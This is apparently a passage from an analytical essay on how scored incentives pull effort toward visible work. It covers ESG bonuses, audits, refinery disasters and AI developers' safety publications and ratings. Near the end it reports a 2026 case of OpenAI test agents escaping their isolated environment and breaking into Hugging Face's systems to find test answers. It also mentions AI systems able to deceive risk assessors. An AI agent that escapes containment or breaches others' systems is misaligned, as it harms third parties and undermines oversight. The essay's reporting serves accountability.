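Critics of these bonuses argue that executives will improve the score even when they know it does no good. Chaigneau and Sahuguet built a model of this behaviour. A manager decides how much to invest in something socially useful, such as cutting emissions, which reduces the company's profit. The board can't see how much good the investment does, so it relies on a score:

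m = γy

Here y is the amount invested and γ is the credit each unit receives in the score, which may be more or less than the unit deserves. The manager can work out γ before he invests, because he knows the business and raters publish their formulas so that investors can compare companies.

Suppose each unit is worth 20 to the board, and investing y units costs the company y² in profit. The board would like 10 units, for a net gain of 200 − 100 = 100. Each unit adds 1.5 points to the score in half of all cases and 0.5 points in the other half. Investors care only about profit, and the board sets the manager's pay so that he values a point on the score as much as 20 of profit.

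The manager invests 15 units when the score is generous and 5 when it is stingy. The average is the 10 units the board wanted, but the net gain is only 75 in either case. The board does best by lowering the value of a point to 16. The manager then invests 12 units or 4, for an average net gain of 80. His foresight therefore leaves the board with a fifth less than it could have gained, and with less social investment on average than it wanted.

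If the manager had to invest before he knew which way the score would be wrong, he would expect one point for each unit and invest 10. The score would be just as inaccurate but would do no harm, because the damage in this model comes from what the manager knows about the errors. An AI developer probably knows quite well which published tests will be easy for its models.

The effect is closer to the distortion that the economist George Baker described than to the displacement in Holmström and Milgrom's model, because the social investment doesn't make the manager's other work harder.

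Chaigneau and Sahuguet also find that a board should tie pay to the score only if it wants more social investment than would maximise the share price. If investors already value social performance, the manager's shares give him a reason to provide it. This could explain why many ESG bonuses are small, without assuming they are just for show.

### Why a single standard can backfire

ESG raters often disagree, which can help in the model because a manager can't easily exploit many different formulas at once. This is a reason for caution about the common standard that many people want regulators to impose. If a second rater scores the same investment, with errors of the same size but independent of the first rater's, and the board uses the average, the two errors cancel half the time. The best value for a point is then about 17.8, and the average net gain rises from 80 to about 89. The gain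 approaches 100 as the board averages more independent scores.

A regulator who replaced several scores with one would undo this. If the errors are independent, the new score would beat the average of the N scores it replaced only if its error variance were less than 1/N of each score's. In the two-rater example, the variance would have to fall by more than half.

Adding a second score can also make things worse if it is much noisier than the first and tends to err in the same direction. The board can't ignore it, because investors react to it and the manager owns shares. Chaigneau and Sahuguet cite research that puts the average correlation between ESG ratings at 0.54. If the two scores' errors were that closely correlated, the second score would do harm once the standard deviation of its noise was about a third greater than the first's.

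The argument for several scores assumes that the board decides in advance how much each one counts. Chaigneau and Sahuguet acknowledge that in practice managers might pick whichever measure makes them look good. Using several raters also doesn't help with work that none of them scores. Ten raters could use ten different formulas and still leave out weight security if they all judged AI developers by the developers' published documents.

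### What companies pay their executives for

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, read the pay disclosures of 97 of the largest US companies. Slightly more than half used ESG measures in their chief executives' pay for 2020. Of these, 80% included measures related to the treatment of employees and 39% included measures related to the environment, but only 4% included any related to suppliers.

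The measures covered only part of what those groups care about. Many companies counted work accidents, and most companies with employee goals included one for diversity or inclusion, but none rewarded its chief executive for raising wages or making jobs more secure. Bebchuk and Tallarita use the multitask theory to argue that such bonuses could leave employees and others worse off overall. They didn't test this; they studied what the contracts reward, and they cite the Chinese factory experiment as evidence of how people respond.

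The rewards were also weak. Only 27% of the companies with ESG measures disclosed how much pay depended on them, and in most of those cases it was between 1.5% and 3% of total pay. Outsiders could seldom tell whether an executive had earned the money. Nine companies disclosed both a target and a result, and only one of them, the electricity company Exelon, gave enough background to judge whether the target was demanding. Exelon rewarded executives for shorter and less frequent power cuts, which are close to ordinary measures of how well an electricity company runs.

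Evidence from Europe also suggests that the incentives are small. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation All Hat and No Cattle?* (2024) describes a study of 674 executives at 73 large companies, in which ESG measures added very little to how much an executive's pay varied. Companies in energy and utilities tended to use more binding measures and give them more weight.

A board that takes the multitask problem seriously might weaken its other incentives, as Holmström and Milgrom recommended. Agarwal, Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation*, looked for this response in the contracts of 5,671 executives at 735 US companies between 2008 and 2023. For each financial target in a contract, they estimated how much the executive's expected pay would change if the share price rose by 1%. The average was $23,560. This average fell by about $4,600,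 or roughly 20%, when a company added an ESG measure, and rose by a similar amount when a company dropped its ESG measures.

The details also fit the theory. Adding an ESG measure weakened the financial incentive when the measure's benchmark and payout were not clearly reported, but made no significant difference when they were. Adding another financial target had no such effect either. Boards chose when to make these changes, so something else could have prompted both the new measure and the weaker financial incentive. But the study compares the same executive's contracts over time, which rules out many simpler explanations.

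This is good evidence that boards write contracts as if the tasks compete. It doesn't show what happens to social performance that no one scores. The ESG bonus could draw executives away from that work, while the weaker financial incentive could leave them more time for it.

### Do the bonuses change anything?

Researchers disagree about whether executives respond to ESG bonuses. Agarwal and colleagues cite international research by Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance*, which links the bonuses to lower carbon emissions and better ESG ratings. But in a 2025 doctoral thesis using 14,219 yearly observations of companies, Wang finds no significant improvement in ESG performance after companies adopt the bonuses.

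In ECGI's *ESG Metrics in CEO Pay*, Gantchev, Giannetti and Hober describe their study of companies around the world, which also found little evidence of better results. They used software to analyse millions of news items and estimate how well each company did on each ESG issue. Boards were more likely to adopt ESG bonuses when the company's overall record was poor, but tended to choose measures on which it was already fairly strong. Companies with more pay measures of any kind then faced less opposition from shareholders.

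If that is right, the bonuses improve a company's reputation without shifting much effort. A company that picks a measure on which it already does well doesn't need to take staff off other work, and neither does an AI developer that chooses which test results to publish.

Even the more favourable studies say little about displacement, because they track emissions and ratings and not the work that raters leave out.

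### Supplier codes and the right to organise

Research on clothing and food suppliers comes closer to testing displacement, because it covers conditions that inspectors can check easily and ones they can't. Many Western retailers require their suppliers to follow a code of labour practice and send auditors to check. *Do Workers Benefit from Ethical Trade?* (Barrientos and Smith, 2007) drew on an assessment of one such code at about 25 worksites in Costa Rica, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and Vietnam.

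They separated the conditions workers experience, such as safety equipment, working hours and wages, from the rights that let workers win better conditions, such as joining a union and bargaining collectively. The code had improved some conditions, above all health and safety, but had done little for the rights. An auditor on a short visit can count fire exits and read wage slips, but will find it much harder to learn whether a worker who tried to start a union would lose her job.

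The pattern would make sense if suppliers did the work that auditors could see. But Barrientos and Smith found little progress on workers' rights, not a decline caused by the progress on safety. Installing fire exits needn't take effort away from welcoming a union. The employer may well have opposed unions all along because they would raise his costs, and in some countries the law restricts independent unions anyway.

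The study also had no comparable group of suppliers without a code, and the retailers had joined an ethical trading scheme voluntarily, so they were probably more committed than most. It supports the claim that audits improve checkable conditions more than others, but it doesn't show whether audits make the others worse.

### Hospitals that buy security and companies that look good

Hospitals give a closer parallel to weight security, since patients can't judge how well a hospital protects their records. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) combines records on more than 5,000 US hospitals with data on 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. It distinguishes substantive adopters, which build security into their daily work, from symbolic adopters, which install it mainly to meet others' expectations.

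Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. The same investments were less effective at symbolic adopters than at substantive ones, and symbolic adopters were more likely to suffer a breach. Even at substantive adopters, the benefits took time to appear. Outsiders could therefore have learned rather little about how safe a hospital's records were from a list of its security products.

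Angst and colleagues did not inspect the hospitals, but sorted them into two groups with a statistical model, based on features such as size, age, ownership and how readily they adopted new technology. The symbolic group contained more small, older and for-profit hospitals, which may have had weaker security for other reasons, such as a lack of skilled staff. Breach records are also incomplete, because a careless hospital may never notice that someone has taken its data. Nor does the study show that symbolic adopters had taken effort away from real security, since they may never have put much into it.

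In *Too Good to Be True*, D'Arcy, Adjerid and colleagues (2020) looked at companies' social responsibility more broadly, separating peripheral activities, such as charitable giving and recycling, from responsibility in a company's main business. Companies that did well on peripheral activities but had a poor record overall were more likely to suffer a data breach.

This could be a sign that good works for show had drawn money from security. D'Arcy and colleagues suggest instead that some hackers have motives other than money and choose targets they regard as hypocritical. If so, a company with security as good as anyone's could still suffer more breaches because more people attack it. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many attacks each company faced and how many it stopped, but companies rarely publish either number.

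### The Texas City refinery explosion

Injury records and lists of security products have a similar weakness. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, published its findings in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

Workers were restarting a unit that separates light petroleum liquids in a tower about 170 feet tall. They pumped liquid in for hours while none flowed out. A faulty instrument showed the level falling, and an alarm that should have sounded did not. The tower overfilled, and liquid poured into an old drum with a stack that opened straight into the air. The liquid shot out of the top of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which caught fire. The people who died were contractors working in or near temporary office trailers that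 managers had allowed to be placed close to the unit.

The refinery's owners had passed up several chances to replace the drum with a flare, which would have burned the escaping vapour safely. Many of the failures behind the explosion were, like this one, failures of process safety (preventing rare disasters such as explosions) rather than personal safety (preventing everyday injuries such as falls and cuts).

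In 2004, the refinery's recordable injury rate, a measure of personal safety, was the lowest in its history. The rate is the number of injuries needing more than first aid for every 200,000 hours of work. It counts a death the same as a cut that needs stitches, so it could hit a record low even though three workers died in accidents at the refinery that year.

A plant's injury rate contains hardly any information about its risk of an explosion. Suppose a refinery with 2,000 workers has 20 recordable injuries a year, or 1 per 100 workers. If neglected maintenance doubles the yearly chance of an explosion from 1% to 2%, the injury rate will stay the same in almost every year. Managers could watch it for decades without seeing any sign of the added risk.

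The rate nonetheless affected pay. The refinery's bonus plan for 2003 and 2004 based 10% of the bonus on safety, measured only by the recordable injury rate, and 50% on cost targets.

A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, then examined safety at all five of BP's US refineries. Its January 2007 report concluded that BP had emphasised personal safety and made real progress on it, but had emphasised process safety less. The panel also thought BP had mistaken its falling injury rates for evidence that process safety was acceptable.

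### Three explanations for the neglect

The case looks like a textbook example of the multitask problem. The company measured and rewarded personal safety, which improved, while process safety suffered. BP's senior executives were the principal and the refinery's managers were the agent. The risk of an explosion was about as hard to see as the risk that model weights will be stolen.

But the bonus plan also points to a simpler explanation, the pressure to cut costs. If bonuses influenced the managers at all, the half that depended on costs should have mattered far more than the tenth that depended on injuries. BP had asked its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25% in 1999, and it set a similar target for 2005, when much of Texas City's equipment was already in poor repair. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting and pressure to produce had damaged process safety. If so, the reward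 for low injury rates may have been almost irrelevant, because managers would have had a strong reason to postpone expensive repairs even without it.

Cost-cutting might have been expected to harm personal safety as well, so the fall in injuries slightly favours the multitask reading. But handrail rules, protective clothing and reminders to drive carefully are cheap compared with replacing the drum, so a manager under orders to save money could have improved the injury rate and put off the repairs even if no one had paid a bonus for either.

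The Baker panel did not find enough information to conclude that BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to cut costs. But managers can underfund maintenance without anyone deciding to, by cutting every department's budget and letting each one choose where to save.

A third explanation is that executives misread the measure. Suppose BP's executives had no bonuses and cared only about preventing explosions. If they believed that a low injury rate meant a safe refinery, they would still have watched injuries instead of the hazards that cause explosions. A better measure of process safety would have helped them, but changing the bonus plan would not have.

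This explanation fits executives in London better than people at the refinery. Consultants surveyed workers there in early 2005 and found that many feared a catastrophic accident. The refinery's safety plan for that year included a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". The people closest to the equipment had not taken the injury rate as proof that the refinery was safe. Either they could not persuade anyone above them to pay for the repairs, or they had other targets to meet.

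The three explanations also reinforce one another. The injury rate made the refinery look safe, which made the budget cuts easier to defend, and tight budgets left managers less time and money for work no one measured. Personal and process safety mostly need different equipment and skills, so they are probably weak substitutes when budgets are not tight. After years of cuts, they would have competed more directly for the remaining money and attention.

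On this evidence, the reward for low injury rates may have contributed to the neglect, but cost-cutting is more likely to have been the main cause. The clearest lesson is that anyone who took the injury rate as a summary of safety, inside the company or outside it, had less reason to ask about the drum.

### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, on 20 April 2010, gas and oil escaped from a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling contractor Transocean. Eleven people died. Senior managers from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work.

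Hopkins (2011), a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, examined their visit in *Management Walk-Arounds*. The visitors paid attention to hazards such as slips and falling objects while the crew was struggling to interpret a pressure test that should have shown them the well was not sealed. The visitors came across the discussion of the test but didn't look into it closely, though some knew enough about drilling to have asked useful questions.

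This is unusually direct evidence that attention to one kind of safety can crowd out attention to another, since the same people could have asked about either. But it covers only a few hours of one day, and the visitors may also have held back to avoid interfering with the crew's work.

Transocean's bonuses for 2010 show how badly a safety measure can fail. The company told shareholders that it had been its best year ever for safety by its own statistics, and it based part of its executives' bonuses on those statistics. After public criticism, several executives gave the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

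As at Texas City, saving money is a serious rival explanation, because it would have given a company the same reason to hurry even without injury statistics. The well was behind schedule, and the rig cost about a million dollars a day to operate. The presidential commission on the disaster found in *Deep Water* (2011) that many of the decisions that raised the risk also saved the companies time and money.

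Some companies have since begun to reward process safety. In Bebchuk and Tallarita's sample, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Dow all considered process safety incidents when setting their chief executives' pay for 2020. ConocoPhillips reported its lowest employee injury rate on record that year, while the number of environmental and process safety incidents stayed flat. An outsider who saw only the injury rate would have thought that overall safety was improving. But the company didn't publish enough for readers to tell whether a flat number of incidents was good or bad.

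### What studying disasters does to the inference

Investigators study Texas City and Deepwater Horizon because they exploded. There may be many refineries with low injury rates and similar bonuses that haven't exploded, but investigators don't write detailed reports on them.

Suppose that 160 of 200 refineries reward their managers for low injury rates, and that five refineries explode. If the reward has no effect on explosions, we would expect four of the five to have had it, and if it doubles the risk, between four and five. Someone who read only the accident reports would find the reward at most of the explosions in either case, and could hardly tell whether it was harmless or doubled the risk.

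Hindsight makes this worse because, after an explosion, every postponed repair looks like an ignored warning, though managers at safe refineries postpone repairs too. Investigators also look for causes they can make recommendations about, which favors pay plans and safety measures over bad luck.

The Baker panel partly avoided the problem by examining the four BP refineries that hadn't exploded, where it also found weaknesses in process safety. This makes it less likely that Texas City was just unlucky. But all five refineries had the same executives and had been through the same budget cuts, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the injury measure from the effect of the cuts. Researchers would need to study refineries with similar budgets but different bonus plans, and count smaller failures, such as leaks, that happen often enough to compare.

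Disasters are still useful for learning how neglect happens, because investigators with legal powers can obtain maintenance records, internal warnings and bonus plans that outsiders would otherwise never see. Texas City is strong evidence that a company can have an excellent safety statistic while its equipment is dangerous. But accident reports can't establish how often the reward for the statistic is to blame.

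## What AI developers publish and what their raters score

AI developers publish research, and outside organisations grade them on what they disclose, but they don't report anything like a refinery's injury rate. If credit from outsiders pulls safety effort toward visible work, that pull might affect which subjects the companies publish on and which of their grades improve.

### Where the research papers cluster

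In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They put each paper in the category that suited it best and considered what a company would gain from each kind of research.

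| Category | Papers | Gain in reputation | Gain in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better ways to train models on people's judgements | 31 | Fewer offensive answers | Large: the models become much more helpful |
| Interpretability (working out from a model's internal numbers how it reasons) | 19 | Weak with customers, stronger with technical recruits | Indirect, but could be significant |
| Robustness (good behaviour in unfamiliar situations) | 10 | Fewer embarrassing failures | Customers can use the model where mistakes are costly |
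| Safety evaluations | 9 | The company can claim that its models are safe | Some lessons about how to make models more capable |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Small while few people worry about them | Possibly negative |
| Six other categories | 8 | Varies | Varies |

The largest category of papers covers the work that most improves the product. This work also helps a company's reputation, so the count can't separate the two motives, but Delaney and colleagues think usefulness is the larger benefit. Safety evaluations have a clearer reputational purpose but account for only nine papers. That number probably understates the work, because companies report many evaluations in system cards, which the count excludes.

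Interpretability research is harder to explain by either motive. Anthropic wrote roughly two-thirds of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain this better than any general business incentive.

They also warn that companies have reason to design evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Paying an outside tester may not solve this, since the tester may want to be hired again. This is Baker's distortion, in which a company does more of what outsiders count without making its models safer.

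Two categories had no papers: safety when AI systems interact with each other, and control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. Only one paper was about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more reason to work on model organisms or interacting systems, and thought progress might be slow without outside funding.

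That forecast now looks doubtful for model organisms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff from all three companies mentor outside researchers on both model organisms and control. So a subject may have had hardly any papers in one period just because it was new.

### Papers since 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also counts safety papers for its index. It takes most of its data from a list that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman kept until July 2025. The list includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm and leaves out system cards.

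| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 |

The other four companies in the index (xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral) had no papers on the list. Three companies wrote 114 of the 127 papers.

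The total hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's output nearly doubled, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a little less. If every company had started getting much more credit for safety papers, most would probably have published more. The pattern looks more like a difference between companies. However, someone else took over the list halfway through 2025, and a paper counts the same whether it took three weeks or three years.

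*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that corporate AI research concentrates on alignment and testing before release, and neglects what happens once people are using the systems. It suggests that commercial incentives may explain the gap.

A company could publish a study of how its chatbot affects lonely users as easily as a study of how the chatbot performs on a test, so this gap isn't between visible and hidden work. But the results of the study on lonely users might embarrass the company and could help someone sue it. Outsiders reward visible work only if it makes the company look good, so concern for reputation could also discourage research that outsiders could easily see.

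### What a publication record leaves out

A list of papers can't show how much hidden work a company does. If a developer published twelve safety papers in each of two years, its security team could have doubled or halved in the second year, and the number of papers would be the same.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had no papers on the Future of Life Institute's list, but it told the Institute in a survey that it logs all internal use of its models, keeps the logs for at least 30 days and checks them for abnormal activity. No one outside the company can verify this. Readers could therefore conclude that Z.ai does no safety work or a lot of it, depending on whether they relied on the list or the survey.

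Companies also have good reasons not to publish. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on how to resist attacks may help attackers, and that research which makes models safer can help competitors make theirs more capable. Sometimes researchers don't want to write a paper. These reasons apply more to some subjects than others. Interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, so a shortage of papers on it would be some evidence of neglect. A shortage of papers about how a company guards its weights is almost no evidence, because a responsible company would keep the details secret.

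Delaney and colleagues left research on preventing model theft out of their count because they treated it as a separate field, so their results can't show whether companies were neglecting it.

### What the raters give credit for

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in six areas. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower and covers what companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point.

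Both raters publish short definitions of their indicators. The table sorts the indicators by what a company has to do to earn credit, though a few could reasonably go in a different row.

| What earns credit | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|
| A document, disclosure, signature or public statement | 19 | 88 |
| Doing some work or giving access, whatever the result | 11 | 12 |
| A good result on a test | 4 | 0 |
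| A good record of conduct | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 100 |

In the AI Safety Index, the top row includes safety frameworks, whistleblowing policies and all ten indicators for information sharing. One of those indicators is whether the company answered the Institute's own survey. The second row covers work such as testing for dangerous abilities, running bug bounties and marking AI-generated content. All four test results are scores on safety benchmarks that outside researchers designed. The last row covers how companies handle serious incidents, military uses of their models, and employees who raise concerns.

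The Institute averages the six areas equally, and the ten information-sharing indicators make up only one of them, so counting indicators could exaggerate the importance of documents. If each indicator had the same weight within its area, documents would still determine about 53% of the overall grade and benchmark results about 7%, though the experts actually chose their own weights.

The Transparency Index measures disclosure, so its top row is full. Twelve of its points require more than disclosure, such as running a bug bounty, releasing the weights or testing a model's risks before release. None depends on whether the test went well. An advantage of this is that a company gets the same point for publishing a bad result as a good one, so it has no reason to look for an easier test.

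Neither index measures how well a company protects its model weights. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess spending on this because companies rarely disclose it. Security does count towards the grade for safety frameworks, where reviewers praised Google DeepMind for a plan that bases its security levels on RAND's. The Transparency Index has one indicator for theft, which a company can satisfy by describing its protective measures.

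A company that wanted better grades would therefore have good reason to write policies, some reason to run evaluations, and almost no reason to improve security beyond what it had already described. The multitask claim depends on this kind of reward. Whether the reward is strong enough to matter depends on how many customers, recruits and officials act on the grades, which neither index measures.

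The Transparency Index includes two indicators that could directly reveal a tilt towards visible work. One covers how a company divides its computing power among its teams, and the other covers how it organises the employees who build and release its model. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed an organisational chart. Anthropic and OpenAI earned none of the nine points for disclosures about computing power. Rough figures for staff and computing power would probably help a thief much less than a description of a company's defences would, so security is a weaker excuse for withholding them.

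### Transparency scores went down

The average score on the Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. If outsiders strongly rewarded disclosure, companies would probably be disclosing more.

Part of the fall comes from a harder test. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 old ones and kept only nine unchanged. They also made some criteria stricter. A company could previously earn a point for a vague list of what its model can do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The researchers also scored a different set of companies, including Chinese developers for the first time.

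The fall is also partly due to some companies no longer disclosing things they had disclosed before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used in training. It didn't do so in 2025, even though it finished among the top three that year. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's website, also reports that companies engaged less with the index. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted wrote a report for them. In 2025 only seven of 23 agreed to, and Anthropic was among those the researchers had to score without one. One company said its team was too busy.

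That excuse would be unlikely if disclosure were strongly rewarded, because a company that expected a report to win customers or recruits would presumably have found someone to write it.

Wan and colleagues noticed that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum they scored, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all finished in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, companies benefit a lot from disclosing more up to a certain level and almost not at all beyond it. A company that had reached that level would have almost no reason to move another engineer from security to disclosure.

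Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher, possibly because business customers ask more questions before they buy. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index. But IBM reported spending only about $10 million to build its model, and a frontier company may feel it has more to hide.

The fall is also weaker evidence about safety work than about disclosure in general, because the index covers many other subjects. Companies were especially secretive about their training data, which copyright holders might use against them in court, and about their computing power, which they may see as a competitive advantage. Even a company with strong reasons to publish its safety work could have stronger reasons to keep its data secret.

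Twelve of the 13 companies published pre-release tests of what their models could do, but only four published pre-release tests of their models' risks. Wan and colleagues think companies publish tests of ability because good results sell the product, whereas a report on risks could expose them to lawsuits. Only three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards work, and only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. The credit for publishing a risk evaluation doesn't seem to have been enough to persuade most of these companies to do it.

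### Did scored items improve faster?

Scores for protecting model weights from theft are the closest thing to a test of the prediction that a hidden item improves faster once a rater scores it. Eleven of the 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study scored zero on weight security at the end of 2024. The Transparency Index added an indicator for weight theft in 2025, and eight of 13 companies earned the point. Wan and colleagues say this was partly because the index prompted some companies to disclose more.

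This fits the prediction, but only for descriptions of the work. The companies and scoring rules also differ between the two studies, and nobody measured a similar unscored item for comparison.

Companies can quickly improve how they describe their work. After Wan and colleagues sent out their first scores in 2025, the companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by almost ten points within about two months. Some of the rise probably came from the researchers learning of things they had missed. Few companies could have changed how they build and guard their models in that time. A rater who looked only at the final scores could easily mistake better disclosure for better practice.

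Wan and colleagues add that a company can earn the theft point with little or no loss of security. Anthropic and Google both earned it, though they had declined to disclose other things on security grounds. So the need for secrecy isn't a good reason to say nothing about security.

The Future of Life Institute kept 35 of its indicators from the previous edition, which makes its grades easier to compare. The table converts the letter grades to numbers, where A is 4 and F is 0, and averages them for the eight companies in both editions. The earlier grades come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

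| Area | What most of its indicators reward | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Work | 1.70 | 1.11 |
| Current harms | Test results and work | 1.36 | 1.44 |
| Safety frameworks | Documents | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| Existential safety (plans and research for extreme risks) | Work | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Governance and accountability | Documents | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| Information sharing | Documents | 2.01 | 1.71 |

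Grades for documents didn't rise faster than grades for work. Grades for safety frameworks rose slightly, but those for information sharing and governance fell. The averages in both declining areas didn't change for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the decline came from the other five companies. The best overall score from the Future of Life Institute has barely changed, going from 2.64 in an earlier edition to 2.67 and now 2.66.

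Grades can also fall because the graders become more demanding. The panel gained a member, and the reviewers criticised companies for defining dangerous abilities too narrowly, which could lower a grade even if the company tested as much as before. The index also can't be used to compare scored items with unscored ones, because it collects no evidence on what it doesn't score.

Legal deadlines may also explain the slight improvement in safety frameworks. The Institute notes that five companies published or updated their frameworks as deadlines in the US and the EU approached. A company that writes a framework because the law requires one may not be seeking a better reputation.

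Some expensive items didn't improve despite being on the list. No company ran a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do something harmful, for the models the Institute assessed. Hardly any company let a truly independent expert check its evaluations. By contrast, filling in a questionnaire is cheap. Five leading companies had done so, which Cumming (2025) called a win in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the press release for the winter edition. In summer 2026 the number was again five, although xAI had dropped out.

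In one survey answer, visible work does seem to get priority. OpenAI, the only company to explain how its outside testing relates to its own use of a model, said that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The tests were therefore complete before the public release, but not before the company's own staff were using the model widely, which outsiders can't see. Concern for reputation could explain this, but so could the difficulty of arranging outside access to an unfinished model.

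### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company in 2023 to pausing the development of more powerful models, or delaying their release, whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment and added public roadmaps for safety work and reports on the risks of the company's models.

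At first sight this is a company exchanging a costly and hard-to-observe form of restraint for documents that everyone can read.

Anthropic gave a different reason, arguing that the risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do, and that it could be counterproductive for one company to adopt strong protections regardless of what its competitors do. Under the new policy it will delay development if necessary, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A safety-minded company that stopped while others went on could lose its influence over how the most powerful models turn out, and the world might be no safer.

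The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were unconvinced. One said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also objected that if every developer makes its restraint depend on its competitors, each can use the others as a reason to continue, and none will stop. The Institute wants Anthropic to restore the promise.

Other companies had also weakened their safety commitments. Google DeepMind said in its first framework that it would pause development in some circumstances and in its second that it might, but it made no such commitment in its third. Meta replaced an instruction to stop at its most serious risk level with one to continue with safeguards. OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities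 grow* (2026) describes the Institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting alternative.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− between the two editions, and Meta's rose from D+ to C−, although both had weakened their promises to stop. Reviewers liked the detail in Anthropic's definitions and thresholds and its provisions for outside review. They may have been right that the new framework was better on the whole. But a company that looked only at its grade would have learned that it could give up a promise to pause and still get a higher grade if the rest of the document improved.

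Even so, the case doesn't fit the multitask model very well. Writing a risk report takes staff time, but pausing doesn't, so the two don't compete for the same engineers. The promise to pause was also visible. It earned goodwill and required no sacrifice until the company had to act on it, so a company that cared only about its reputation would have been reluctant to drop it.

Racing explains this better. Suppose the promise earned a company goodwill worth 10 a year, and a pause would cost it 200. If the chance of having to pause each year is 2%, the expected cost is 4 and the promise is worth keeping, but at 10% the expected cost is 20, which is more than the promise earns. As models became more dangerous and competitors caught up, both the chance and the cost of a pause would have increased, even if outsiders valued the promise as much as ever.

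A company that didn't intend to keep its promise could have left it in place and broken it later. Anthropic drew criticism for dropping its promise openly, but doing so gave outsiders a more accurate idea of what it would do. By June 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together on terms that everyone could verify.

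The new policy may also make some hidden work easier to see. If Anthropic removes a lot of information from the public version of a risk report that covers a highly capable model, it must show at least one outside reviewer a version with only the cuts needed to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer comments on the quality of the analysis and whether the public cuts were justified. Many employees also see the full reports, so a misleading public version would be harder to hide.

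Anthropic also aims to record all critical activity in its AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. But it presents some stricter controls, such as dividing up internal access and enforcing usage rules against everyone up to the chief executive, only as recommendations for the whole industry.

The policy also acknowledges that AI systems will do much of the research and analysis behind future risk assessments, and that these systems may be able to deceive. So an outside reviewer who found a report's reasoning sound would still need to know whether its evidence could be trusted.

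## Incidents and insider accounts: evidence on the work outsiders cannot see

When a safety control fails in public, the company has to explain what the control was, who was watching it and what they did when it began to fail. Outsiders then learn about hidden work they could hardly have asked about before, as they did after Texas City. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to give such explanations because their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests.

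Like the refinery explosions, these failures are a skewed sample, and the company that failed usually writes most of the account. But they can show how a company treats a safety problem while only its own staff know about it, which grades and publication counts can't show.

### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, which take long series of actions without a person directing each one. It also switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment without internet access, but they got out. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to the test.

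Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that also described what its staff had noticed earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
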